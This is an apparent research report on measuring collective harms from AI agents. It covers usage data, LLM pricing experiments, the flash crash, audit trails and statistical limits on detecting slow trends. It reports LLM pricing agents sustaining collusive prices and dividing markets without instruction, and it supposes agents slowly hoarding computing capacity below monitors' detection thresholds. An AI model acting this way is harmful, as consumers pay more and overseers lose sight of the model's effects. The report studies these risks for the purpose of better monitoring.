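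Even an agent's principal may have little idea how much the agent consumes. Twelve of the agents either gave users no way to monitor usage or notified them only when they reached a limit.

Almost all the agents in the index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and this shared dependence is relevant to market influence. But the index counts products, not instances, so an agent with ten thousand users has the same weight as one with ten million. The index therefore can't be used to calculate how much of any market depends on each family.

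The index also partly supports Stein's choice of data, since 20 of the 30 agents can use MCP tools. However, developers often promote their own private connectors over open MCP servers, and Stein's count doesn't include those connectors.

### What a model's developer can see

Model providers can observe agents at work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls that customers' agents made using Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules prevented staff from reading them. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls.

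About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

With an irreversible share of 0.8%, a task with 50 calls would have about a one in three chance of including at least one irreversible call if such calls were spread evenly and independently ($1 - 0.992^{50} \approx 0.33$). In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so some tasks would include several and most none.

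Reversible calls matter as much as irreversible ones for slow accumulation. A request to reserve five more processors would probably count as reversible and low-risk. Anthropic rated each call separately and could not reliably link a customer's calls into sessions, so it couldn't have noticed the same request being repeated every morning.

The study has a similar gap on market influence. One group of calls involved agents trading cryptocurrency for profit with little human direction, and Claude scored the group high on autonomy and low on risk. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

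Anthropic can see whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest one in a thousand turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while a typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. New users let the agent work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving steps in advance to supervising the agent as it works.

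### What users say about their own dependence

The closest evidence on dependence is a survey in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 users to a sample of their sessions from mid-May to early June. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Sixty-eight percent said they learned more with AI, and the users who most often delegated whole tasks were about as likely to say this as everyone else.

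This is mildly reassuring about loss of skills, though Anthropic points out that respondents were judging themselves and that their skills could still be eroding. Someone who hasn't written a report unaided for a year may not know how much slower they have become. The sample is also unusual. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions.

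More importantly, the survey asked what share of people's work AI could do, but not how easily they could take that work back. Two accountants could both say that AI can do 80% of their work, even if one still prepares a full set of accounts by hand every month and the other has forgotten how.

In the introduction to a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. They would notice if it disappeared, but it is less clear that they would lose much, because many could switch to a competing coding agent within days.

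AI use appears to be spreading beyond programming. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, the ten most common tasks on Claude's consumer service made up 19% of traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. Businesses also delegate more than individuals do. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business uses through its programming interface involved delegation, compared with about half of uses on the consumer service.

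According to the June report, conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. An outage that day would have affected far more taxpayers than one a month later, so a measure of dependence based on average use would understate the harm an outage could do at peak times.

### Agents' share of code and web traffic

Code is one of the few areas where agents leave public traces. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with activity by coding agents more than doubled after late 2025. A project counts toward this share whether an agent corrected one spelling mistake or wrote all the code, so the share doesn't measure how much work agents do in each project.

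Stein found a faster change among newly published MCP servers, where the share with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. A server counted if it had at least one sign, such as a line crediting an agent, a settings file for an AI tool, or a contribution from a known bot account.

Stein checked this method on 197 projects by running a commercial detector of AI-written text on their documentation. The first method identified 55 projects and the detector 85, but only 24 appeared on both lists. Two unrelated methods would overlap on about 24 projects by chance (55 × 85 / 197), so each method's result gave almost no information about the other's. One explanation is that they measure different things, since a developer can write code with an agent and the documentation by hand, or the reverse. Either way, an "AI share of code" depends heavily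 on which trace of AI use the researcher counts.

*AgentLogs* (2026) contains much more detail about a narrower group, coding agents that run in the cloud on GitHub projects. It has 28.5 million tool calls, an average of about 46 per session with a usable log. More than three quarters of the calls read or changed files or ran commands. Starting sub-agents, planning, using memory and browsing together made up less than 3%, so at least in this setting, agents rarely delegated work to other agents.

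The dataset is also useful for estimating shared-model exposure. Claude models ran 56.4% of sessions and GPT models 17.5%, while 25.3% had no model recorded. These shares are enough to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, where anything above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated:

| What counts as shared | Shares used | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Model family, if the unrecorded sessions used many small families | 56.4% and 17.5% | About 3,500 |
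| Model family, if all the unrecorded sessions used Claude | 81.7% and 17.5% | About 7,000 |
| The agent product | 98.8% for GitHub's Copilot | About 9,800 |

The missing records alone could double the index by model family. The figure for products is high partly because the data come from GitHub's own platform, where its Copilot agent has an advantage. Agents that developers run on their own computers could be much more varied.

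Claude's share of these sessions is relevant to market influence, and it is the closest thing in these sources to a measurement of a condition that makes collective harm more likely. A flaw in Claude could affect more than half of these sessions at once. The shares don't show whether such a flaw has ever occurred or what harm it caused.

Agents' share of web traffic is harder to establish than their share of code. The security company HUMAN reported that ChatGPT's agent made up 7% of the agent traffic it recognised, but that figure could stay the same while agents grew from 1% to 20% of all visits. A website could estimate agents' share of its own visits, but the estimate would be too low if it counted many agents as people and too high if it counted simpler automated programs as AI agents. Even an exact share of visits would be a poor measure of agents' effects, because an agent might compare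 200 pages before buying one pair of shoes, while a person might buy ten pairs from the first page they see.

### What it would take to measure harm

None of these sources measures accumulated resources, market influence or dependence. They measure adoption, what agents are able to do, and in the case of *AgentLogs* how far agents share a model. To measure the harms themselves, researchers would have to add other data:

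| Source | Harm it bears on | What a measure of that harm would need |
|---|---|---|
| Stein | Growing resources and market influence | Amounts that agents spend and hold |
| *The 2025 AI Agent Index* | Market influence | Each agent's share of activity in a market |
| Anthropic's tool calls | Growing resources | Calls linked by customer, with the amounts reserved and released |
| Anthropic's survey | Dependence | Tests of how well people work without AI, and how fast they could replace it |
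| *AgentLogs* | Market influence | Records of errors that agents made together, and their cost |

Adoption figures are still useful. Agents can't corner a resource in a market they haven't entered, so very low adoption would be good evidence that a harm is not imminent. Counting downloads every month also costs much less than auditing thousands of companies, and a government can use the count to decide where to audit.

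It is a mistake to treat a lack of visible harm in such data as evidence of safety. Stein writes that structural risks from agents, meaning harms from large-scale use rather than from one faulty system, are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised. This may well be right, but if agents had been slowly accumulating computing capacity since 2024, neither the number of downloads nor the share of action tools would have shown it.

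Of these sources, Anthropic's sample of tool calls would probably need the fewest changes to measure growth in the resources that agents hold. Anthropic calls for ways to link calls into sessions while protecting privacy, which it says needs research and cooperation across the industry. With such links, it could calculate how much each customer's agents had reserved and not yet released, at least where the calls included the amounts. It would still miss whatever the same customer's agents reserved using another company's model.

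## What has monitoring of automated pricing and trading caught and missed?

Markets are the best-documented case of outsiders monitoring many automated decision-makers at once, and they are unusually easy to monitor. A petrol price or a share order is a timestamped number, so monitors don't have to infer what an agent was doing from a transcript. Trading also passes through relatively few venues, and regulators can compel firms to provide records, whereas most measurements of AI agents rely on what companies choose to publish. Most of the software in these markets is simpler than an AI agent that can browse, hire and buy. If monitoring came too late in markets, it would probably do worse with general agents, but its successes in markets may not carry over to them.

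### How price data revealed an effect at German petrol stations

Since 31 August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a unit of the Bundeskartellamt, the national competition authority. The unit passes the prices on to consumer apps and websites, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these reports to study 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The stations' margins, meaning the pump price minus tax and the regional wholesale price, averaged 8.3 cents a litre.

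The researchers didn't know which stations used pricing software, because neither the stations nor the suppliers disclose it. Trade publications suggested that software based on machine learning had become widely available in Germany in mid-2017, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations behaved. They measured how often each station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to a rival. For each measure, they tested every week as a possible turning point and picked the one where behaviour before and after differed most. A sudden change in one measure could have many causes, such as a new manager, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two measures changed suddenly within four weeks of each other.

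This method identified 3,323 adopters, about 21% of stations, and more than half of the breaks occurred in the spring and summer of 2017. At stations with a break in the number of price changes, the average rose from six a day to nine. Response times fell from 64 minutes to 54 at stations with a break in that measure.

A simple comparison of margins before and after adoption showed almost no effect. But adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors than other stations. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can make adoption easier by paying for equipment or training, and its decision shouldn't depend on conditions at one station. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%. Two of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in *Algorithmic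 Pricing and Competition* that the overall effect was about 15% in the version published in 2024. That version used four measures of behaviour, including how prices responded to the weather and to crude oil.

The effect depended on who else in the postcode had adopted. These are the 2021 estimates:

| Stations in the postcode | Who adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | That station | No clear change |
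| Two | One of them | No clear change |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents, or about 38% |

The pattern suggests that competition weakened where programs faced each other, since stations without rivals should have gained too if the software had only become better at forecasting demand. For markets of two or three stations where every station adopted the software, Clark and Ershov report an increase of almost 40%, while MSI (2024), an announcement of a talk by Ershov, reports 30%.

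Prices rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank, in two-station markets where both stations adopted automated pricing. A driver would hardly notice this among the ordinary swings in fuel prices. The increase also appeared slowly, with margins up an estimated 0.6 cents in the first six months after both stations adopted, 1.2 cents in the next six, and 3.9 cents after a year. Only the last figure was statistically distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 7.4 cents. That estimate rests on roughly 100 pairs of stations, few of which the researchers could follow for long after adoption.

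The stations' behaviour suggests that the programs learned not to compete. When both stations in a market had adopted the programs, the chance that one would match the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no similar change for price increases. In markets without adopters, the station that usually charged more undercut its rival on about one day in ten, but this practically stopped where both had adopted. If the programs had instead simply been bad at competing, margins should have been high at first and fallen as the programs improved.

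The main weakness is that nobody has confirmed these stations used the software. One supplier, a2i Systems, told the researchers it had never been active in Germany, although a trade magazine had reported that its product was on sale there. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software. A census would also show whether neighbouring stations used the same program, which price data can't reveal.

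Assad and colleagues released the first version of their paper in 2020, about three years after the software seems to have spread. A regulator running the same tests every month could have found the effect sooner, but would still have needed about a year of data after adoption to see it clearly. Even then, the regulator might not have been able to do much. Clark and Ershov point out that competition law in most countries targets explicit communication between firms, so a firm doesn't break the law by adopting pricing software on its own.

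The Bundeskartellamt's *Competition conditions in the refining and wholesale of fuels* (2025) reported that fuel stations had gone from four or five price changes a day in 2014 to an average of 18 in early 2024, and that drivers had become less likely to buy when prices were low. It suggested further study.

The effect of a later change in the same market was much easier to detect, because the change had a known date and applied to every station at once. Since 1 April 2026, German stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared the two weeks before the rule with the two weeks after and found that petrol margins had risen by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no clear effect on diesel. But there were no unaffected stations for comparison, and the Iran War had disrupted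 oil prices a month earlier, so we can be less sure what caused the rise than when it happened.

### Prices that rise without an instruction to collude

Laboratory experiments can reveal more than price data because researchers know exactly which programs are competing and what their instructions are. The best-known early experiment, by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much each action will eventually earn in each situation. Two such programs set prices for competing firms, with no instruction to collude and no way to communicate except through prices. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a price cut with several periods of lower prices before gradually raising them again.

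The programs gave each period's profit 95% as much weight as the previous period's. They also needed a lot of practice, and their profits changed little for more than 500,000 periods. If a period lasts a few minutes, that is at least a year, which Assad and colleagues note is consistent with the delay at the petrol stations.

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. Before setting each price, the model saw up to 100 periods of results and its own notes from the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise profit "in the long run", with no numerical discount factor and no mention of cooperating with the competitor.

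The researchers compared two prompts, and prices ended up above the competitive level under both. One prompt repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and the other reminded it that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. The first prompt led to higher prices than the second, with profits close to what a monopolist controlling both firms would earn. A regulator reading either prompt would have found little to object to.

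Fish and colleagues then tested whether concern about a price war helped keep prices up. They went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set prices again. Across 3,024 trials, the new prices were higher by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Notes about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. Such experiments are impossible with human sellers, and an outside monitor would need access to the agent's notes and model to run them.

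The result seems to extend beyond one old model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Their follow-up work in 2025 found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and ended up dividing the market between themselves. A monitor that compared only the prices of rival sellers of one product could miss this, because each product might have just one serious seller left. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) examines how to reduce such behaviour.

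These markets are very simple, usually with two sellers and stable demand. High prices would probably be harder to sustain with dozens of sellers, new entrants and customers who bargain.

### How short a horizon would prevent collusion?

Punishment deters a seller from cutting its price only if the seller cares about what happens afterwards, so short-horizon agents might seem unable to collude this way.

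Suppose two firms charge the monopoly price, and each expects that if either undercuts the other, both will charge the competitive price from then on. Let $\pi^C$ be a firm's profit per period while prices stay high, $\pi^D$ its profit in the one period when it undercuts, and $\pi^N$ its profit under competition. If $\delta$ is the weight of the next period's profit relative to this one's, keeping the price high pays when

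$$\frac{\pi^C}{1-\delta} \ge \pi^D + \frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^N}.$$

In the market that Fish and colleagues used, each firm earns 33.75 per period at the monopoly price and 22.29 under competition. Under their demand formula, a firm that undercuts the monopoly price can earn at most about 41.2. The threshold discount factor is therefore $(41.2 - 33.75)/(41.2 - 22.29)$, or about 0.39. Calvano and co-authors used essentially the same market, and their programs behaved roughly as this predicts. The programs captured over 80% of the possible gain from collusion at a discount factor of 0.95, but only about 16% at 0.35.

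Agents could be far too short-sighted to consider the long-run effects of high prices and still be patient enough to keep prices high, because a threshold of 0.39 is low and a period here is only the time a rival needs to respond. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per day gives almost no weight to a harm one year away, but is easily patient enough to collude with a rival that responds the next day. If rivals respond within an hour, even an agent that gives tomorrow's profit only 1% of the weight of today's has an hourly discount factor of $0.01^{1/24}$, or about 0.83, which is more than twice the threshold.

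A discount factor of exactly zero, as in MONA, would remove this incentive. But MONA adds an overseer's approval to the reward, and an overseer who works for the seller might well approve of avoiding a price war. High prices can also arise without foresight, for example if programs make correlated mistakes while searching for the best price.

A deployer also can't rely on telling a language model to be less patient. Fish and colleagues changed the second prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Average prices fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, and the model's plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, increased the model's focus on it. But the test provides little evidence about truly myopic agents, because an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 also prefers earlier profit.

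Nobody outside the suppliers knows what time horizon the petrol stations' pricing programs used. Some suppliers advertised higher long-term revenue and fewer price wars, which suggests that at least some programs optimized for more than the next sale.

### The flash crash and the records nobody had joined

US share and futures prices had already fallen about 4% on 6 May 2010 when they dropped another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Anyone with a price feed could see this happening, but nobody could explain it at the time.

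A joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate US share and futures trading respectively, traced the fall to a mutual fund company's program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As it sold, high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading interrupted the fall in that market.

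The program's one-minute window gave it a very short horizon. The danger came from how other programs responded, although the limit on its share of volume looks like a sensible precaution when considered alone.

The investigators took almost five months to explain about half an hour of trading. Shares and futures had different regulators, and each trading venue kept its own records. The formats and clocks didn't match, and share-trading records often named the broker but not the customer. The 2010 report was still incomplete, because it didn't mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home near London. In 2015, US authorities charged him with contributing to the crash by placing large futures orders that he intended to cancel. How much he contributed is still disputed.

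### Adding up large traders, then everyone

The SEC responded with two systems for joining records. The simpler one, adopted in 2011, covers large traders. Anyone whose trades reach two million shares or $20 million in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must register with the SEC and give their identification number to every broker they use. Brokers attach the number to their records and provide these on request, so the SEC can add up one trader's activity across several brokers. The system doesn't cover traders below these thresholds, even if a thousand of them use the same program and sell at the same moment.

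The Consolidated Audit Trail tracks each order for US shares and options from when a customer places it until it is executed or cancelled, and links it to the customer. The SEC proposed it within three weeks of the crash and originally wanted reports in real time, but the rule it adopted in 2012 gave firms until the next morning, which is soon enough to investigate but too late to intervene. Brokers began reporting only in 2020. The trail still leaves out futures, so it would not contain the sale that the official report blamed for the crash.

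The audit trail has also cost much more than planned. In 2016, the SEC estimated that it would cost $55.8 million a year, but the 2025 budget was more than $248 million, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026). In July 2025, a federal court invalidated the plan for funding the trail but suspended its decision so that the SEC could do an economic analysis, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

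XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) describes cost-saving changes in March 2026 that shorten data retention and reduce some processing and reporting. Shorter retention may matter little for investigating a sudden crash, but the oldest records are the most important ones for finding a trend that builds over many years.

Privacy has been just as contentious. In *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns* (2026), SEC commissioner Hester Peirce calls the trail "perilous to privacy" and wants the agency to rethink financial surveillance more broadly. In 2025, the SEC stopped requiring firms to report individual investors' names, addresses and years of birth, though a coded identifier still linked each person's accounts. The dispute resumed in July 2026 over leaked SEC case files. Randall (2026) reports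 in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor* that the American Securities Association, an industry group, took the leak as proof that holding personal data is a continuing risk.

Removing small investors' identifiers would protect those investors and leave total trading visible, but it would make it harder to count the owners behind many small accounts.

In April, the SEC (2026) asked for public comments as part of a continuing review of the trail, citing concerns about civil liberties and cybersecurity as well as cost. In November, it proposed taking over the trail from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it and paying for it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that firms would continue to supply substantially the same data, and that the public can comment until 25 January 2027.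 SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, supports the proposal, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). SIFMA had already argued in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the existing arrangement led to insular decisions and large cost overruns.

### When outside monitoring worked, and when it came too late

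The speed of detection varied enormously, even between two studies of the same petrol prices:

| Event | Time for the effect to appear | Time until outsiders documented it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing software at petrol stations, 2017 | About a year | About three years | Nobody knew who had adopted it |
| Noon rule for petrol prices, 2026 | Immediate | Less than a month | No unaffected stations for comparison |
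| Flash crash, 2010 | Minutes | Almost five months | Separate records and regulators |

The German studies worked because complete price records existed before anyone knew what to look for in them. If reporting had begun in 2018, Assad and colleagues could not have seen how stations behaved before the software arrived. They used wholesale prices to separate sellers' margins from the cost of fuel, and stations that had not adopted the software as a baseline. Because the data were public, the researchers also didn't need permission from a regulator or a petrol company to look for a problem that neither had reported.

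In 2010, a perfect audit trail with next-morning reports would have shortened the investigation from months to perhaps days, but the reports would have come too late to limit the harm, because prices recovered within half an hour. When harm happens that fast, monitoring can improve the rules for next time, but only limits already in place can provide protection during the event. The petrol case allowed much more time for action, but no authority was both looking for the effect and had a clear legal basis for acting on it.

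A monitor of AI agents could try to reproduce the conditions of the German studies in the market for computing capacity. Data centres would report rental prices and free capacity every day, starting before agents account for much of the market. The monitor would also need data on electricity and chip costs, and some regions or types of computing where agents are rare, for comparison. It would still need to know who was using agents, since an agent's reservation may look the same as a person's.

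However, publishing such data to everyone may have contributed to the problem it exposed. Assad and colleagues point out that Germany's real-time price reports also let each station's software track its rivals and respond to price cuts almost at once, which makes collusion easier to sustain. Jung and colleagues note that Austria publishes only the prices of the cheaper half of its stations, which gives stations a reason to compete for a place on the list. A regulator of computing markets could similarly collect every price but publish only some of them, or publish them after a delay, as long as independent researchers could still apply to see the full data.

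## How small or slow a trend can a monitor detect?

Researchers could show that margins at German petrol stations had risen by almost 4 cents a litre, but only with about a year of prices from after two neighbouring stations had both adopted pricing software. With the same noise, detecting a rise a tenth as large would have taken about a hundred times as much data. A single agent's effect may be much smaller than that, but a monitor can add up the figures for many agents. How much this helps depends on how much of the noise in those figures cancels out.

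### What a million small effects add up to

Suppose each agent in a fleet starts to use one more processor-hour a week than it needs, while its weekly use normally has a standard deviation of about 100 hours. Nobody watching one agent would notice the increase, because the signal-to-noise ratio (the shift divided by the standard deviation) is only 0.01.

Let $d$ be the shift per agent, $s$ the standard deviation of each agent's noise and $N$ the number of agents. The shifts all point the same way, so they add up to $Nd$. If the noise is independent, high and low figures partly cancel. The variances add up to $Ns^2$, so the standard deviation of the total is $s\sqrt{N}$, and the ratio for the whole fleet is

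$$\frac{Nd}{s\sqrt{N}} = \frac{d}{s}\sqrt{N}.$$

With $d/s = 0.01$, the ratio is 0.1 for 100 agents, 1 for 10,000 and 10 for a million. A common standard for detection is a ratio of 3, which normally distributed noise exceeds about once in 740 readings. One week's total would therefore be more than enough to detect the trend with a million agents, but far too little for a company that ran 100.

In practice, the noise isn't independent, because a holiday or a cloud outage changes many agents' use in the same week. If the noise of any two agents has correlation $r$, the variance of the total is $Ns^2[1 + (N-1)r]$. As $N$ grows, the ratio approaches a limit:

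$$\frac{d}{s}\sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}} \;\to\; \frac{d}{s\sqrt{r}}.$$

A correlation of 0.01 is enough to remove almost all the benefit of a large fleet:

| Agents | Ratio with independent noise | Ratio with correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0995 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

After the first few hundred agents, only monitoring for longer improves detection. Averaging $n$ independent weekly totals multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{n}$, so raising it from 0.1 to 3 takes 900 weeks, or about 17 years. With a correlation of 0.0001, reaching 3 would take about nine weeks.

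A monitor can also subtract some of the shared noise by comparing the region it watches with one that has few agents. If both regions have the same holidays and cloud outages, the difference between them varies less than either one does. Removing 90% of the shared variance this way would raise the limit from 0.1 to about 0.32 and cut the wait from 900 weeks to about 90, as long as the comparison added little noise of its own.

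### When one month resembles the next

The 17-year figure applies only if the weekly readings are independent. If a busy week tends to follow another busy week, each reading partly repeats the one before. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring weeks, fading steadily for weeks further apart, three readings provide about as much information as one independent reading, so the wait would be 52 years.

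So far the shift has stayed the same size once it began. Many of the effects in question would keep growing, which makes them easier to detect as time passes. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out how long this takes for environmental records such as ozone levels. They count a trend as detectable if a test at the 95% confidence level would find it nine times out of ten. The number of years of monthly data is then roughly

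$$n^* \approx \left(\frac{3.3\,\sigma}{|\omega|}\sqrt{\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}}\right)^{2/3},$$

where $\omega$ is the trend per year, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the monthly noise and $\phi$ the correlation between one month's noise and the next. Because of the exponent, a trend half as steep takes only 1.6 times as long to detect, whereas a fixed shift half as large takes four times as many readings.

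Their results depend only on the ratio of noise to trend, so they apply equally to the price of renting a processor. If that price has monthly noise of 10%, the monitor needs this many years:

| Trend in the price | Months independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 3.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 0.5% a year | 16.3 | 23.4 | 33.3 |

At 5% a year, the price would have risen by about 18% by the earliest of these dates and by a third by the latest. The formula assumes the monitor estimates the starting level from the same data as the trend. If that level were already known from long records made before agents arrived, detection would take about 2.2 years instead of 3.5, which is a good reason to start collecting data early.

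The choice of what to measure can matter even more. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that the same 5% trend per decade in surface ozone would take 12 years to detect at Cape Grim in Tasmania and 56 years in Samoa, where the readings are much noisier. But a noisier place can be the better choice if its trend is larger. For ultraviolet radiation, a given trend could be detected sooner in Tallahassee than in Detroit, but the expected trend was larger in Detroit, so Detroit's would probably be detected first. Similarly, a monitor might detect the effects of agents sooner in a noisy market with many agents than in a calm one with few.

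A change in measurement can look like a trend. Suppose a large deployer begins to mark its agents halfway through a five-year series, which raises the recorded total by 10% overnight. A straight line fitted to the series would show growth of 3% a year even if nothing had grown. If the date of the change is known, the analysis can allow for a jump of unknown size, but it then needs roughly 50% more years of data to detect the same trend. Running the old and new counts side by side for a while shows how large the jump was, so less extra data is needed.

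A trend is hardest to detect when the baseline wanders. Suppose agents raise a price by 0.2% a month. If the price otherwise scatters by 2% around a fixed level, the formula gives a detection time of about two years. If it instead moves by a random 2% each month from the previous month's level, detecting the trend with the same confidence takes about 90 years. Reading the price every day wouldn't help, because only the first and last readings help estimate the trend.

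A few years of data may not show which kind of noise is present. Cohn and Lins (2005) point out that people rarely dispute the size of an observed trend in records such as river flow and air temperature, but that its statistical significance depends on what they assume about the noise. Two analysts could agree that computing prices rose by 20% but disagree about whether chance explains the rise, even before asking whether agents caused it.

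### A test that runs all the time

These formulas are meant for a single test at the end, but a monitor tests every month, and each test is another chance for a false alarm. If the monthly tests were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm within five years would be 95%.

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. Its best-known method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The test keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. If $f_0$ describes how likely each reading is under the baseline and $f_1$ how likely it is after the change, then reading $x_n$ updates the total $W$ by

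$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right).$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $W$ reaches a threshold. For example, suppose it is looking for a rise of 0.63 standard deviations in a normally distributed indicator. The evidence from a reading that lies $x$ standard deviations above the baseline is then $0.63x - 0.2$:

| Month | Reading $x$ | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
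| 1 | −0.4 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.14 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.79 |

The evidence averages −0.2 a month before the change, so the total keeps returning to zero, but the total climbs once the average rises to +0.2. Because the total never goes below zero, ten quiet years don't leave a negative total that a new trend would first have to offset.

Raising a monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows a simulated series that shifts by 0.1 standard deviations after 500 readings. The shift is too small to see by eye, but with a threshold of 2, the test found it 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have found it sooner, but would have caused a false alarm at reading 112. The 60-reading delay was lucky, since the average delay for so small a shift would be a few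 hundred readings.

A better algorithm can't shorten these delays much. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that Page's test is close to the best possible when false alarms are rare. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that it is exactly the best by Lorden's measure, the average delay under the least favourable circumstances. His proof applies when readings are independent and both $f_0$ and $f_1$ are known. To shorten the delay without accepting more false alarms, a monitor needs more readings or more informative ones.

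### From three seconds to three years

Nagaraj and Lee apply this theory to monitors of AI agents. Let $\Delta$ be the time between readings, $\alpha$ the false-alarm level, and $\mathcal{D}$ the information in each reading, which is the average evidence that a reading adds after the change. The average detection delay is

$$E[D] = \Delta\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathcal{D}}\right).$$

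The half accounts for a change starting, on average, midway between two readings. The remaining term is the number of readings the running total needs to reach a threshold of $\log(1/\alpha)$ when it rises by $\mathcal{D}$ per reading. For normal noise, $\mathcal{D}$ is half the square of the shift measured in standard deviations, so a shift of 0.63 gives 0.2.

If each reading carries 0.2 units of information and the false-alarm level is 0.001, a monitor needs about 35 readings to detect a change. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, a monitor reads a trading agent every 0.1 seconds, so the delay is 3.5 seconds. With monthly readings, it would be 35 months. For the fleet whose ratio was stuck at 0.1, each weekly total carries only 0.005 units, so the delay would be about 26 years. This is longer than the earlier figure of 17 years, partly because the change could begin at any time and this monitor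 has to keep false alarms rare until it does.

The delays in seconds and months are hard to compare directly because this theory sets the false alarm rate per reading. A level of 0.001 means one false alarm per 1,000 readings on average. With monthly readings that is one in 83 years, but at ten readings a second it is one every 100 seconds, which is too often for a trading desk. Limiting the trading monitor to one false alarm a year would lengthen its delay to about 10 seconds. Allowing the monthly monitor one every five years could shorten its delay to 21 months.

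A monitor that watches more indicators has more false alarms. If a statistical office tracked 100 independent indicators, each with one false alarm in 83 years, it would have to investigate a false alarm about every ten months. Making each test a hundred times stricter would restore the original rate but raise the detection delay from 35 months to 58. The delay therefore grows much more slowly than the number of indicators, but an indicator is worth including only if detecting a trend after almost five years would still be useful.

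Frequent readings help only if they contain new information. Suppose an indicator yields 0.2 units of information every day and the days are independent. An office that reads it on one day each month needs 35 months to detect the trend. An office that averages all the days in each month collects about six units per reading and needs less than two months. Infrequent publication is therefore a small problem if the underlying data are complete.

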